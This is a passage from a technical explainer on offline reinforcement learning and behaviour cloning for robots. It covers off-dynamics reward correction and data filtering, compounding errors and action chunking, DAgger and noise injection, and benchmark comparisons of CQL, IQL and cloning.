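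The correction works much better when a transition is impossible in the target. If a locked gate blocks the ledge there, none of the recorded arrivals could happen, and Δ would be minus infinity. Liu and colleagues clip it at −10. With η = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, each arrival then loses its entire reward, and the long way is clearly better. With the same weight, a ledge that is only slicker drops from 0.95 to 0.92. Most published demonstrations resemble the locked gate, with walls that exist only in the target or joints that no longer move as far.

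Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MOBODY* that the KL term can become ill-defined when the outcomes in the two environments barely overlap, and they suspect that this destabilises training. In a nearly deterministic simulator, even a modest change in gravity can produce a next state that the source environment never reaches from the same state and action.

Weighting each record by the probability ratio itself, instead of adding the ratio's logarithm to the reward, would give the correct answer at the junction. Each arrival counts 0.63 times and each slip 8 times, which makes the estimate for the ledge 6.0. But five slips carry 40% of the total weight, and in longer tasks a few such records can dominate training. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this *importance weighting* and found it performed poorly. In this example it also gives no information beyond the target sample, because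 6.0 is the average of the ten target trips.

### Opportunities that the source log lacks

Correcting rewards can discourage a policy from relying on transitions that are impossible in the target, but it cannot reveal transitions that are possible only there. The theory behind DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a map where an obstacle blocked the short path in the source but not in the target. With 100,000 corrected source transitions and no target records, the policy never found the short path. It gradually learned to take that path as they added 1,000 to 10,000 target transitions to the training data. The policy learned about the path from the target records, so it cannot learn a shortcut that appears in neither the source nor the target data.

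*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) identifies another weakness of DARC. DARC trains a policy whose trajectories *in the source* resemble good trajectories in the target, but the policy's actions have different effects in the target, so performance usually drops there. The paper proposes treating the source trajectories as demonstrations and training a second policy to reproduce their sequence of states in the target.

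### Keeping only the useful source records

A filter leaves the rewards alone and discards source records that do not fit the target. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents a filter called LoDADA, designed for environments that differ in some places and agree in others. A single classifier for the whole state space may be too strict where they agree and too lenient where they do not. LoDADA works in smaller regions:

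1. Group the next states in the target log into clusters, usually 30 or 50 for simulated walking robots.
2. Assign each source transition to the cluster nearest its next state, and discard transitions that are far from every cluster.
3. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell source from target using the state and action, and use its output to estimate a KL divergence.
4. Keep 90% of the source records in clusters with a low divergence, 80% in the middle group and 70% in clusters with a high one.
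5. Train IQL on what remains, giving more weight to source records that look more like target records and penalising actions unlike those in the target log.

Even the worst clusters keep most of their records, because stricter filtering left parts of the state space uncovered and lowered performance.

The third step has a weakness that DARC's second classifier was meant to remove. Suppose all ten target trips took the ledge. Among the trips that arrived, the source log has 95 by the ledge, 25 by the long way and one by the stairs, while the target sample has six, all by the ledge. A classifier would learn that any trip by the long way came from the source, and LoDADA would count those trips as poorly matched, although the long way is identical in both buildings. LoDADA assumes that differences between the logs within a cluster mainly reflect dynamics, but here they reflect which routes people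 happened to try.

Filtering by dynamics alone can also select useless data. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, using Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Half of their million source records came from random movements of a robot identical to the target, and half from an expert controlling a robot with a larger head. A filter based only on dynamics, set to keep a quarter of the records, kept only random movements. A filter that also used quality kept records of both kinds, and its policy scored 67 instead of 39, where 100 is expert performance.

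They trace the problem to the theory behind earlier filters. That theory bounds the difference between a policy's return in the source and its return in the target. A policy that is equally bad in both has a difference of zero, so a small bound does not mean a good policy. Qiao and colleagues instead bound the *shortfall* of a policy π̂ from the best target policy:

shortfall in the target ≤ | J_S(π̂) − J_S(π*) | + C × (largest total variation distance between P_S and P_T) + ε

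Here J_S is the return in the source, π* is the best policy that the source log supports, and ε is how far π* falls short of the best possible source policy. The constant C grows with the square of the horizon. Choosing records with matching dynamics reduces only the second term. The first term depends on whether the records are good enough to learn from.

Their method, DVDF, therefore gives each source record a combined score:

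score = λ × (fit with the target's dynamics) + (1 − λ) × (advantage of the action, rescaled)

A network learns the first part by picking out the target's true next state from a group that also contains next states from the source. The second part comes from offline RL on the source log alone. Qiao and colleagues set λ to 0.7 and keep the better-scoring half of each training batch.

The advantage has to be estimated from the source data because the target sample is too small, and at the junction that estimate is misleading. The value term would favour keeping the ledge records, and only the dynamics term could count against them.

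Neither filter is well suited to a change in probabilities, because arriving by the ledge and slipping are both possible in the target. To bring the ledge's average down to 6.0, a filter would have to keep all five slips and discard about 87 of the 95 arrivals. Filters make more sense when each action has a nearly certain outcome, since a source record then either matches the target or doesn't.

### Learning a model of the target

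Guo and colleagues argue that reward correction and filtering both concentrate training on regions where the source and target environments are similar, so the methods tend to fail when the change is large or the best target behaviour lies outside those regions. Guo and colleagues propose learning a model of the target and training the policy in it.

A few thousand transitions are too few to train such a model from scratch. A model trained on the pooled logs resembles the source, and one trained on the source and then fine-tuned on the target does not separate what the two environments share from what has changed. MOBODY, the method of Guo and colleagues, builds that separation into the network. It is based on the observation that reaching the same next state may take different actions in the two environments. For instance, a robot with a heavier body needs more force to make the same movement.

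The model turns the state into a list of numbers z = φ(s), adds a term that represents the effect of the action, and decodes the result into a next state:

source: s′ ≈ T( z + ψ_S(z,a) )
target: s′ ≈ T( z + ψ_T(z,a) )

The two environments share the state encoder φ and the decoder T, so these components can be trained on the large source log. Only the action encoders, ψ_S and ψ_T, are separate. The small target sample is needed mainly to fit ψ_T, which represents how strongly each action pushes the robot. The rest of the model predicts the effect of that push.

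Training combines three errors. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. The second compares z + ψ(z,a) with the encoding of the actual next state, which forces the action encoders to capture what each action does. The third measures how well the model reconstructs the starting state when the action term is set to zero, on the assumption that the state doesn't change without an action. This assumption is convenient for learning a representation, but it is false for a robot in mid-air, which keeps moving even when it takes no action.

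MOBODY then simulates trajectories from recorded states and lowers their rewards where the model is uncertain. It trains a Q-network on these trajectories, the target log, and source records corrected as in DARA. The policy maximises Q with a cloning penalty like that of TD3+BC. The penalty is stronger for actions with a high estimated value in the target, because cloning every source action equally would pull the policy towards actions that no longer work there.

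The assumption of shared structure suits environments that differ by a heavier body or a weaker motor, where some other action restores the old effect. It doesn't suit the ledge, because no action at the junction makes the target's ledge as safe as the source's. A model trained with squared error also predicts a single next state, so for a step that ends in either arrival or a fall, it would predict a state between the two, much as simple cloning steers between two ways around a pillar.

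### How many target trips are enough

All these methods depend on how accurately the sample represents the target, and ten trips are too few to estimate the ledge's slip rate precisely. With 4 slips in 10 trips, the 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from about 0.12 to 0.74, so the ledge could be worth anything from 2.6 to 8.8. The two routes are equally good at a slip rate of 0.30, which is well inside the interval. Even if the true rate were 0.40, about one sample in six would contain two slips or fewer and make the ledge look like the better route.

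With 100 trips and 40 slips, the interval narrows to between 0.30 and 0.50, which is only just enough to settle the matter. The designers would then have as many ledge trips from the target as from the source, and would hardly need the source log to estimate the ledge's value. They would also have let the robot fall 40 times, which is the kind of harm that learning from recordings was supposed to avoid.

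Five thousand transitions have to cover every situation the robot meets, so they are less generous than they sound next to ten trips. Divided among 30 to 50 clusters, they come to between 100 and 170 per cluster. LoDADA coped well with up to half of the target data removed, but deteriorated more noticeably when only 10% to 20% remained. At 10%, each cluster would have 10 to 17 transitions.

Some combinations are much more fragile. In one of Liu and colleagues' walking tasks, halving the target sample from 200,000 transitions to 100,000 cut the score of DARA with CQL from 93.3 to 0.1, and that of DARA with BCQ from 57.2 to 29.7. Someone who cannot test the policy has no easy way to tell in advance how fragile their combination will be.

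One sensible response is to use the sample to set the limits for worst-case planning. At the upper end of the interval, a slip rate of 0.74, the ledge has a worst-case value of 2.6. If the robot also made ten trips by the long way without failing, the same kind of interval would allow a failure rate of up to 0.31, which gives the long way a worst-case value of 4.8. The designers would then choose the long way after 20 target trips, without having to guess a radius.

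### Priors over many environments

Experience of other environments can also make up for a small sample. Suppose the designers consider every slip rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before they see any target trips. After 4 slips in 10 trips, the probability that the rate exceeds 30% is about 79%, and the expected return from the ledge is 5.8. The long way is then better on average, although the sample alone could not rule out the ledge.

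*Domain randomisation* uses a prior but no target sample. It randomly varies a simulator's settings and seeks the policy that does best across all of them. Liu and colleagues used it to train the policies that collected their robot data, varying the robot's mass between 0.95 and 1.1 times its normal value and its motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the technique often works but is sensitive to which settings are varied and over what range. Most work on meta-learning, which also uses many environments, assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the training environments.

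Both approaches need a prior that includes the target. If the designers had only seen buildings with slip rates below 25% and ruled out anything higher, they would value the ledge at 7.5 or more however many falls they saw in the target, so they would never take the long way.

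## Do small copying errors grow into failures?

When an expert records the data in the target environment, the main worry about cloning is drift, in which small errors lead to unfamiliar states and then to larger errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves the log-loss guarantee described earlier, under which regret need not grow with the horizon. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the machine is easy to control and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Both theorems are correct, but the first suits a choice among a few buttons, while the second suits continuous actions such as steering angles and motor commands.

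### What it means for a machine to be stable

Suppose we run the same machine twice, from different starting states and with different actions. The machine is *exponentially stable* if there are constants M ≥ 1 and θ < 1 such that, after t steps,

distance between the two states ≤ Mθᵗ × (distance at the start) + M Σₖ θᵗ⁻ᵏ × (difference between the actions at step k)

With M = 1 and θ = 0.9, a system pushed 10 cm off its path is at most 3.5 cm off after ten steps and 0.4 cm off after thirty. The effect of a single wrong action fades in the same way.

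Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the machine is stable both when nobody reacts to its state (*open loop*) and when the expert controls it (*closed loop*). These assumptions aren't enough to make cloning safe, because they don't cover the machine under the clone's control. If the machine is stable then too, the clone does worse than the expert by at most a constant times its copying error, however long the task. But someone who has only a log, and doesn't know how the machine responds to actions, cannot check whether it is stable under the clone's control.

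### Two machines with identical logs

The proof centres on a pair of machines that produce the same demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The numbers below describe one such pair. The state is x and y, which we can think of as a robot's sideways offset and its lean, and the controller chooses u and v.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
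| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

With u = v = 0, both machines settle back to zero. Under its own expert, each machine removes any offset in one step and reduces the lean by 40% per step.

Suppose every demonstration starts with some lean but no offset. The offset then stays at zero, and in both logs the expert chooses u = −0.3y and v = 0 while y shrinks by 40% per step. The logs are identical, and neither contains the expert's response to an offset.

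A smooth clone that matches these demonstrations must behave roughly like u = ax − 0.3y near zero, where the data do not determine a. Each step multiplies the offset by 1.2 + a on machine 1 and by −0.95 + a on machine 2. The offset shrinks on machine 1 only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on machine 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap, so every choice of a makes at least one machine unstable. The best compromise, a = −0.125, multiplies the size of the offset by 1.075 per step on both machines, or by about 1,400 over 100 steps.

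Copying the expert is dangerous, even though doing nothing would be safe on both machines. On machine 1, an offset changes the lean, and the lean pushes the offset back towards zero. The expert's −0.3y term cancels that push, which does no harm because the expert also corrects the offset directly. A clone is dangerous because it copies the cancellation without learning the direct correction.

The full proof also needs something to cause the first offset. Half of the episodes therefore start in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated function of the state that the learner can only estimate. Let ε be the copying error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is a problem on which the expected extra cost is at least of order

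min{ 1.05ᴴ × ε, a fixed limit }

At H = 100, the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130. Here, a *simple* policy depends smoothly on the current state alone and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

The theorem limits the policy regardless of how it was trained, so it also applies to offline RL trained only on expert data. Rewards do not help, because the cost function is the same for every machine in the proof. Pessimism does not help either, because the log has no records of what happens after an offset. The theorem does not cover logs that contain other behaviour, and Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much suboptimal data would help.

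### Ways around the result, and a case with none

A one-dimensional machine shows how more complicated policies can escape. Let the next state be either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, where the learner doesn't know the sign. Any smooth, fixed response makes the error grow for one of the two signs. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid this:

- A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x cancels the error exactly on one of its first two steps. At worst, the error grows by a factor of 2.4 once and then disappears.
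- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first step and respond correctly from then on.
- A policy that picks one of the two responses at random has an even chance of removing the error at each step. Very large errors remain possible but quickly become rare.
- A deterministic policy can switch between the two responses depending on the size of x. It needs infinitely many abrupt switches as x approaches zero, so it is not smooth.

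These are theoretical devices, but popular robot policies share some of their features. A diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state, and a policy that commits to several actions at once does not choose each one from the current state. In simulations of the hard machine, a clone trained with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and diffusion policies that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. The machine settles by itself, so over long runs random commands, or none at all, beat every learned policy that chose one action at a time.

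Cloning also works better when the expert's states are spread out in every direction around the usual path, because the log then includes the expert's corrections for each kind of deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with such data, the error of ordinary cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon, as long as the expert keeps the machine stable.

Small copying errors can grow exponentially, whatever the algorithm, if the machine is unstable without feedback and the log contains only narrow expert trajectories. A two-legged robot that falls when its controller stops reacting is one such machine. For some unstable machines with enough state variables, every algorithm has an extra cost of at least order min{2ᴴε, 1} over H steps, even if its policy uses memory, randomness and abrupt switches. With ε = 0.001, 2ᴴε exceeds 1 after ten steps.

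### Why the log-loss guarantee does not settle the matter

Foster and colleagues bound the probability that a clone will disagree with the expert at least once in an episode. This works when there are a few discrete actions, because the clone can often choose exactly the same one as the expert. With continuous actions, a clone that steers 12.3001 degrees when the expert steers 12.3 already counts as disagreeing.

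Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which the action is a function of one number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number. A learner can estimate this function from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that it fails to match a new action exactly is 1. The bound then guarantees only that the regret cannot exceed the largest possible return. Rounding every action to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but it would also introduce a small action error, which may grow exponentially.

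The lower bounds prove that small errors grow in some problems, but they don't show that most robots face such problems. Foster and colleagues' Walker2d clones, for example, showed no such growth despite their continuous actions. We need experiments to find out how much drift matters for real robots, and many of the most informative ones concern *action chunking*.

### Action chunking

A chunking policy predicts several future actions and carries them out before observing the state again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, note that leading systems do this for as long as half a second to a second at a time. It is surprising that this helps, because a robot cannot correct its mistakes without using its sensors. In other kinds of control, the best robots usually replan as often as they can.

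Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain the benefit of action chunking through stability. If the machine is stable in open loop, a deviation fades while a chunk runs. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the policy's reaction to the next observation could enlarge it fivefold. After a chunk of 16 steps, 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 of the deviation remains, so even a fivefold increase leaves it smaller than it was originally. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a whole trajectory is at most a constant times the copying error, however long the trajectory is. Predicting a chunk but replanning after every action does not give this protection.

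Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested other explanations by comparing chunking with a *delayed* policy. This policy picks a new action at every step, but it uses an observation from several steps earlier. They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. Libero-90 has 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The table shows success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay:

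| Tasks | One action from the current view | Chunks | One fixed delay | Random delay at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Delayed policies succeed on Libero even though they make as many decisions as an ordinary clone and do not plan their actions together. This counts against two common explanations of why chunking helps, namely that it reduces the number of decisions and that it keeps successive actions consistent. Chunking might also help because predicting chunks teaches the network better internal features. Lazzati and colleagues found such a benefit when a policy executed only the first few actions of a chunk, but policies trained directly with a delay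 did equally well without it.

They attribute the benefit of old observations partly to human habits. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did. When opening a drawer, for example, people paused at the handle before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current state cannot distinguish the start of the pause from its end. An observation from before the pause contains that information.

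Old observations also contain less accumulated error. For smooth, deterministic machines, Lazzati and colleagues show that an ordinary clone's error can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps, but with chunks or delays of k steps it grows at most as (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 10, the first factor is about 10³⁰ and the second about 3 × 10¹⁰. The second is still far too large to be reassuring, so the comparison is more useful than the bound itself.

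On Robomimic, a single delay was not enough to match chunking, but choosing a random delay at each step recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy acts as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Training several policies separately and combining them raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5% without any new data. In three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task, random delays matched or beat chunking, and both did much better than acting on the current view.

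### What happens to an error once it occurs

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether deviations fade. In simulations of twelve manipulation tasks, Goyal added an error to one action, about the size of a trained policy's typical error, and replayed the remaining actions unchanged. He then measured how the distance from the undisturbed run changed over the next 24 steps. He counted a state as stable if, by the fitted trend, the distance at least halved over those steps, unstable if it at least doubled, and unresolved if the change was smaller or too uncertain.

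Depending on the task and the source of the states, 0% to 5.5% of states were stable, 3% to 31% were unstable, and the rest were unresolved. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped an error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink, and only 3 to 88 states per task were confidently stable under replanning.

When measured over eight steps instead of 24, the unstable share rose to between 40% and 85%, while the stable share stayed below 7%. Deviations typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off. This gives little support to the assumption that the machine absorbs errors during a chunk, but it also isn't the runaway growth described by the lower bounds. Some robots take commands as relative movements, so one wrong command may shift all later positions, causing a deviation that persists without growing.

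### Which explanations survive

Human habits have the broadest support as an explanation for why chunking helps. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from scripted experts that differed only in whether they relied on the past. When the expert used only the current state, replanning after every action usually worked better than executing several actions as a chunk. On one furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding errors changed the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. When the policies saw a long enough history, chunking no longer helped.

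Park and Levine found a larger role for drift. In two tasks from OCBench, their simulated benchmark, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that executed 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did well. Both kinds of policy had an endless supply of new demonstrations, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. Park and Levine then made the scripted demonstrator choose a fresh random plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on the past. This narrowed the gap between the policies but didn't close it, and they think compounding errors may account for the rest.

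Random delays worked well on OCBench but did not fully match chunking, possibly because of the control rate. OCBench robots act 50 times a second. Lazzati and colleagues report that delayed policies worked at 15 to 20 actions a second but fell short of chunking at 50 to 60. People do not make new decisions 50 times a second, so successive actions at that rate are closely linked. Keeping actions consistent therefore seems to matter at high control rates, though it is unnecessary at lower ones.

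The evidence for the ensemble effect is good but comes mainly from one research group. Passive damping by the machine is the weakest explanation for these tasks, based on Goyal's measurements. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is still valid wherever its assumption holds.

Drift may also explain why more demonstrations sometimes made Park and Levine's clones slightly worse. They suggest that a policy that overfits a smaller dataset follows the nearest recorded trajectory more closely, which keeps it in familiar states. They have not tested this directly, but they found that the difference between a clone's actions and the scripted expert's predicted success better when measured in states the clone reached than on held-out demonstrations. Measuring the error in those states requires running the policy, which someone with only a log cannot do.

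### Memory and causal confusion

Showing the policy its recent history can help when human actions depend on the past, but it can also lead to *causal confusion*, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. For example, a driver braking at a red light is almost always still braking a moment later. A clone that sees its previous action can therefore predict the recorded actions well by repeating it, but it can then stay stopped when the light turns green.

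Park and Levine found that adding history lowered the prediction error but could also lower the success rate, even with unlimited data. They consider causal confusion and the larger number of unfamiliar situations that come with a longer input to be possible causes. *BPP* (2026), a paper on imitation with long histories, reports that predicting longer chunks of actions reduced such misleading correlations but did not remove them. Training on chunks of 50 actions helped even when the robot executed only ten before replanning. Zeng and colleagues got better results from long histories with a two-encoder network designed to use them, so the outcome probably depends on how the policy processes its history.

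### Letting the expert correct mistakes

The standard remedy for drift is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The learner runs its current policy, an expert labels each state the policy reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on the old and new data. After several rounds, the data include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

Foster and colleagues give a regret bound for DAgger of order μH log|Π|/n, where H is the horizon, n is the number of episodes and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The number μ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if a car drifts towards the verge and the expert can steer back, but it can be as large as the whole return if the car goes over a cliff. If μ does not depend on H, the bound is linear in H, but so is the earlier bound for log-loss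 cloning with dense rewards. Foster and colleagues also prove that live corrections cannot improve on cloning in general without further assumptions. That comparison assumes that the clone can match the expert's actions exactly, so it has little bearing on continuous control.

DAgger cannot be used with only a fixed log. It needs an expert available to label new states, and it has to run an imperfect policy on the real machine, where mistakes can do harm. The log cannot supply the missing labels because it does not record what the expert would have done in states the expert never reached.

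Some of this information can be collected while the expert is still in control. Zhang and colleagues analyse *noise injection*, which works as follows:

1. Record some demonstrations normally.
2. In the others, add a small random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out.
3. Store the action that the expert intended, not the disturbed one.
4. Train an ordinary clone on all the demonstrations.

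A disturbance that produced an offset of 0.1 would be enough to distinguish the two machines above, because with no lean, the expert's next u would be −0.12 on machine 1 and +0.095 on machine 2.

Storing the intended action keeps the noise out of the training labels. The undisturbed recordings matter because the disturbances also move the expert away from its usual path. Zhang and colleagues show that with only disturbed recordings, some error can remain however much data the learner has. They prove that with both kinds, cloning avoids exponential error growth even on machines that are unstable without feedback control, if the machine's dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert keeps the machine stable. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise improved the clone about as much as DAgger-style methods did. With a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than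 those methods.

An operator can also put the robot out of position before some recordings, then record its return to the normal path. The recording should leave out the move that put the robot there, or the clone will learn that move too. Goyal likewise recommends training on disturbed states paired with their recovery actions.

These methods have to be planned before recording begins, so a company with an archive of smooth, expert driving cannot add the missing recoveries afterwards. They are also suitable only where small disturbances are harmless. A warehouse robot can tolerate a few centimetres of wobble, but nobody should add random noise to a patient's drug doses.

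## On data from the target environment, does offline reinforcement learning beat cloning?

The three-way rule recommends cloning when an expert recorded the data in the target environment, and offline RL when a non-expert did. Using offline RL on non-expert data is easy to defend, because a clone copies its demonstrator's mistakes. The case for cloning an expert is less obvious, because the expert's log may also contain rewards, which cloning ignores. In their 2022 comparison, Kumar and colleagues asked whether offline RL can use those rewards to outperform cloning with the same amount of data. In earlier experiments on one set of simulated robot-hand tasks, some researchers had found offline RL ahead on expert data and others had found cloning ahead, possibly because they had tuned the methods differently.

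### Two guarantees and a tie

Kumar and colleagues study tasks whose total reward is at most 1, such as those that pay once for success. Their clone copies the recorded proportions of actions in every state it has seen and acts at random elsewhere. Apart from constants and logarithms, with regret measured against the optimal policy and N recorded steps, they prove

regret of cloning ≤ (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

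regret of conservative offline RL ≤ √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

The first term for cloning is the reward lost by copying someone who was not optimal, and more data does not reduce it. At the junction, where C* is 1.26 and H is 1, this term is 0.13 of the largest possible reward. The clone of the mixed log actually lost 0.55 out of 10. The second term comes from states missing from the log. Both terms for offline RL shrink as N grows, but the larger one shrinks only as 1/√N.

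With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps, the formulas give:

| C* | Bound for cloning | Bound for offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 5.01 (no information) | 0.12 |

An expert who chooses wrongly on one step in 500 has a C* of about 1.002, so very little human error is enough to remove cloning's advantage in this comparison. But these are upper limits, and either method may do much better than its limit.

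For data from a perfect expert, Kumar and colleagues also prove that every learning method has expected regret of at least order |S|H/N on some problem with C* = 1. Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no offline method can improve on its rate by more than such factors in the worst case. The hard problems are again those of Rajaraman and colleagues, in which rewards recorded on the expert's path give no information about the states missing from it.

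Offline RL therefore needs a favourable feature of the task or the data to beat cloning. Kumar and colleagues identify three: starting states that change after the data are recorded, few states where the exact action matters, and noisy data that cover the good path well.

They tested the first in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a different direction. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy. When the same policy's data came from different starting squares, offline RL did much better. The general bound does not explain this well, because its first term measures the harm cloning does by copying bad actions, and the optimal policy took none.

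### Critical states

A robot can steer in many directions and still get through a wide corridor, but only a few directions work at a narrow doorway. Kumar and colleagues call states like the doorway *critical*. A state is non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, meaning actions whose optimal value is within ε/H of the best. A robot that takes any good action at each of H such steps loses at most ε in total.

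Rewards are useful in non-critical states because the learner only has to distinguish a large group of good actions from the bad ones. In the analysis, the probability that offline RL picks a bad action falls exponentially with the number of records in that state. A clone's corresponding error falls only in proportion to 1/N, because the clone also copies the demonstrator's occasional bad choices. At critical states the two methods do about equally well.

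Kumar and colleagues conclude that offline RL can match or beat cloning if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, which is about one step per episode. But their assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because the data must be near-expert, with C* within 1/N of 1, and must also include several records of every action in every state. With C* that close to 1, only about one record in the whole log should show an action that the optimal policy never takes. So the theorem is better evidence for how rewards could help than for how often they do.

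The advantage disappears when every state is critical. Kumar and colleagues give the example of walking along a cliff, where any wrong step ends in a fall. A surgical instrument beside an artery and a car on a narrow mountain road are in much the same position. People would most like something safer than a clone for these tasks, but the critical-state argument gives no reason to expect offline RL to be safer.

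Safety requirements can also create critical states. Many steering angles will take a robot down an empty corridor, but if people stand along both walls and the robot must not touch them, most of those angles are no longer acceptable.

### Learning from failed attempts

Offline RL can have a larger advantage over cloning on noisy data than on expert data. A failed attempt that starts on the expert's path shows what happens after a wrong action, so a method that uses rewards can learn to avoid that action, while plain cloning would copy it.

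The logged data must still cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits often. Formally, for some number b between 0 and 1, any state-action pair on which the optimal policy spends at least b/H of its time must make up at least a fraction b of the data. When this holds with b of order √H/N, Kumar and colleagues derive a regret bound for offline RL that grows as √H, compared with H for cloning expert data.

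That comparison is weaker than it looks because the total reward is at most 1, so a bound of √H is consistent with a policy that gets no reward. A larger b can make the bound informative, but then the log must contain many more records of each step on the good path. The practical case for noisy data has to come from experiments.

Kumar and colleagues ran theirs with CQL. In three manipulation tasks, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, in two cases after clearing an obstruction. The expert dataset for each task held 5,000 successful trajectories. The noisy dataset was the same size but came from a scripted controller that managed to open or close drawers only 40% to 50% of the time. The other tasks were the AntMaze mazes and a set of human demonstrations with a simulated hand. The table gives success rates in per cent, with expert data in all but the last column:

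| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starts in the data | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| AntMaze, large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an object first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
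| Hammer a nail | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Open a door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Twirl a pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

Training on noisy data made far more difference than the choice of method did on expert data. CQL trained on data with many failures opened the drawer and grasped the object 92.4% of the time, while behaviour cloning trained on demonstrations that all succeeded did so 33.2% of the time.

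Cloning won at opening the door and in the large maze, where no method did well. The results for the medium maze and the pen are too close to call with three training runs each. Kumar and colleagues also trained both methods on the last million steps recorded by an agent learning seven Atari games. Cloning beat tuned CQL at Pong (109.8 to 105.8) and Q*bert (121.5 to 98.5). CQL won the other five, including Asterix (80.2 to 41.1).

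A success rate of 33.2% is surprisingly low for a clone trained on 5,000 successes. These clones chose one action at a time, and later work found that action chunking can rescue such policies from almost complete failure. A chunked clone might have closed part of the gap on the drawer tasks, but it could have learned from the failed trajectories only by copying them.

Collecting noisy data involves mistakes that are harmless in a simulator but can do damage outside one. Kumar and colleagues suggest running a clone and adding its trials to the log, or perturbing recorded trajectories in a simulator. Dropping objects for a few thousand trials may be acceptable in a laboratory, but on the cliff, good coverage of wrong actions would mean recording falls.

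### A real robot arm

Simulated logs often contain random or half-trained behaviour that nobody would allow on expensive hardware. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) used about 3,000 trajectories, most of them successful, from careful scripted controllers on a real robot arm. They then ran more than 3,500 test trajectories. The tasks were reaching a position, sliding a heavy glass lid, lifting the lid, and placing it on a chopping board.

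They compared cloning with IQL and two other offline methods. AWAC learns values and keeps its policy close to the data, while MOReL learns a model of the environment and trains a policy inside it. The best score for each approach, when it trained only on data for the task itself, was:

| Task | Cloning | Offline RL | Best offline RL method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.924 | 0.925 | AWAC |
| Slide | 0.681 | 0.767 | IQL |
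| Lift | 0.823 | 0.880 | IQL |
| Pick and place | 0.818 | 0.750 | MOReL |

IQL's two wins were statistically significant, and cloning won the hardest task. Offline RL never beat cloning by much, even though it had a slight advantage in the comparison because its score was the best of three methods.

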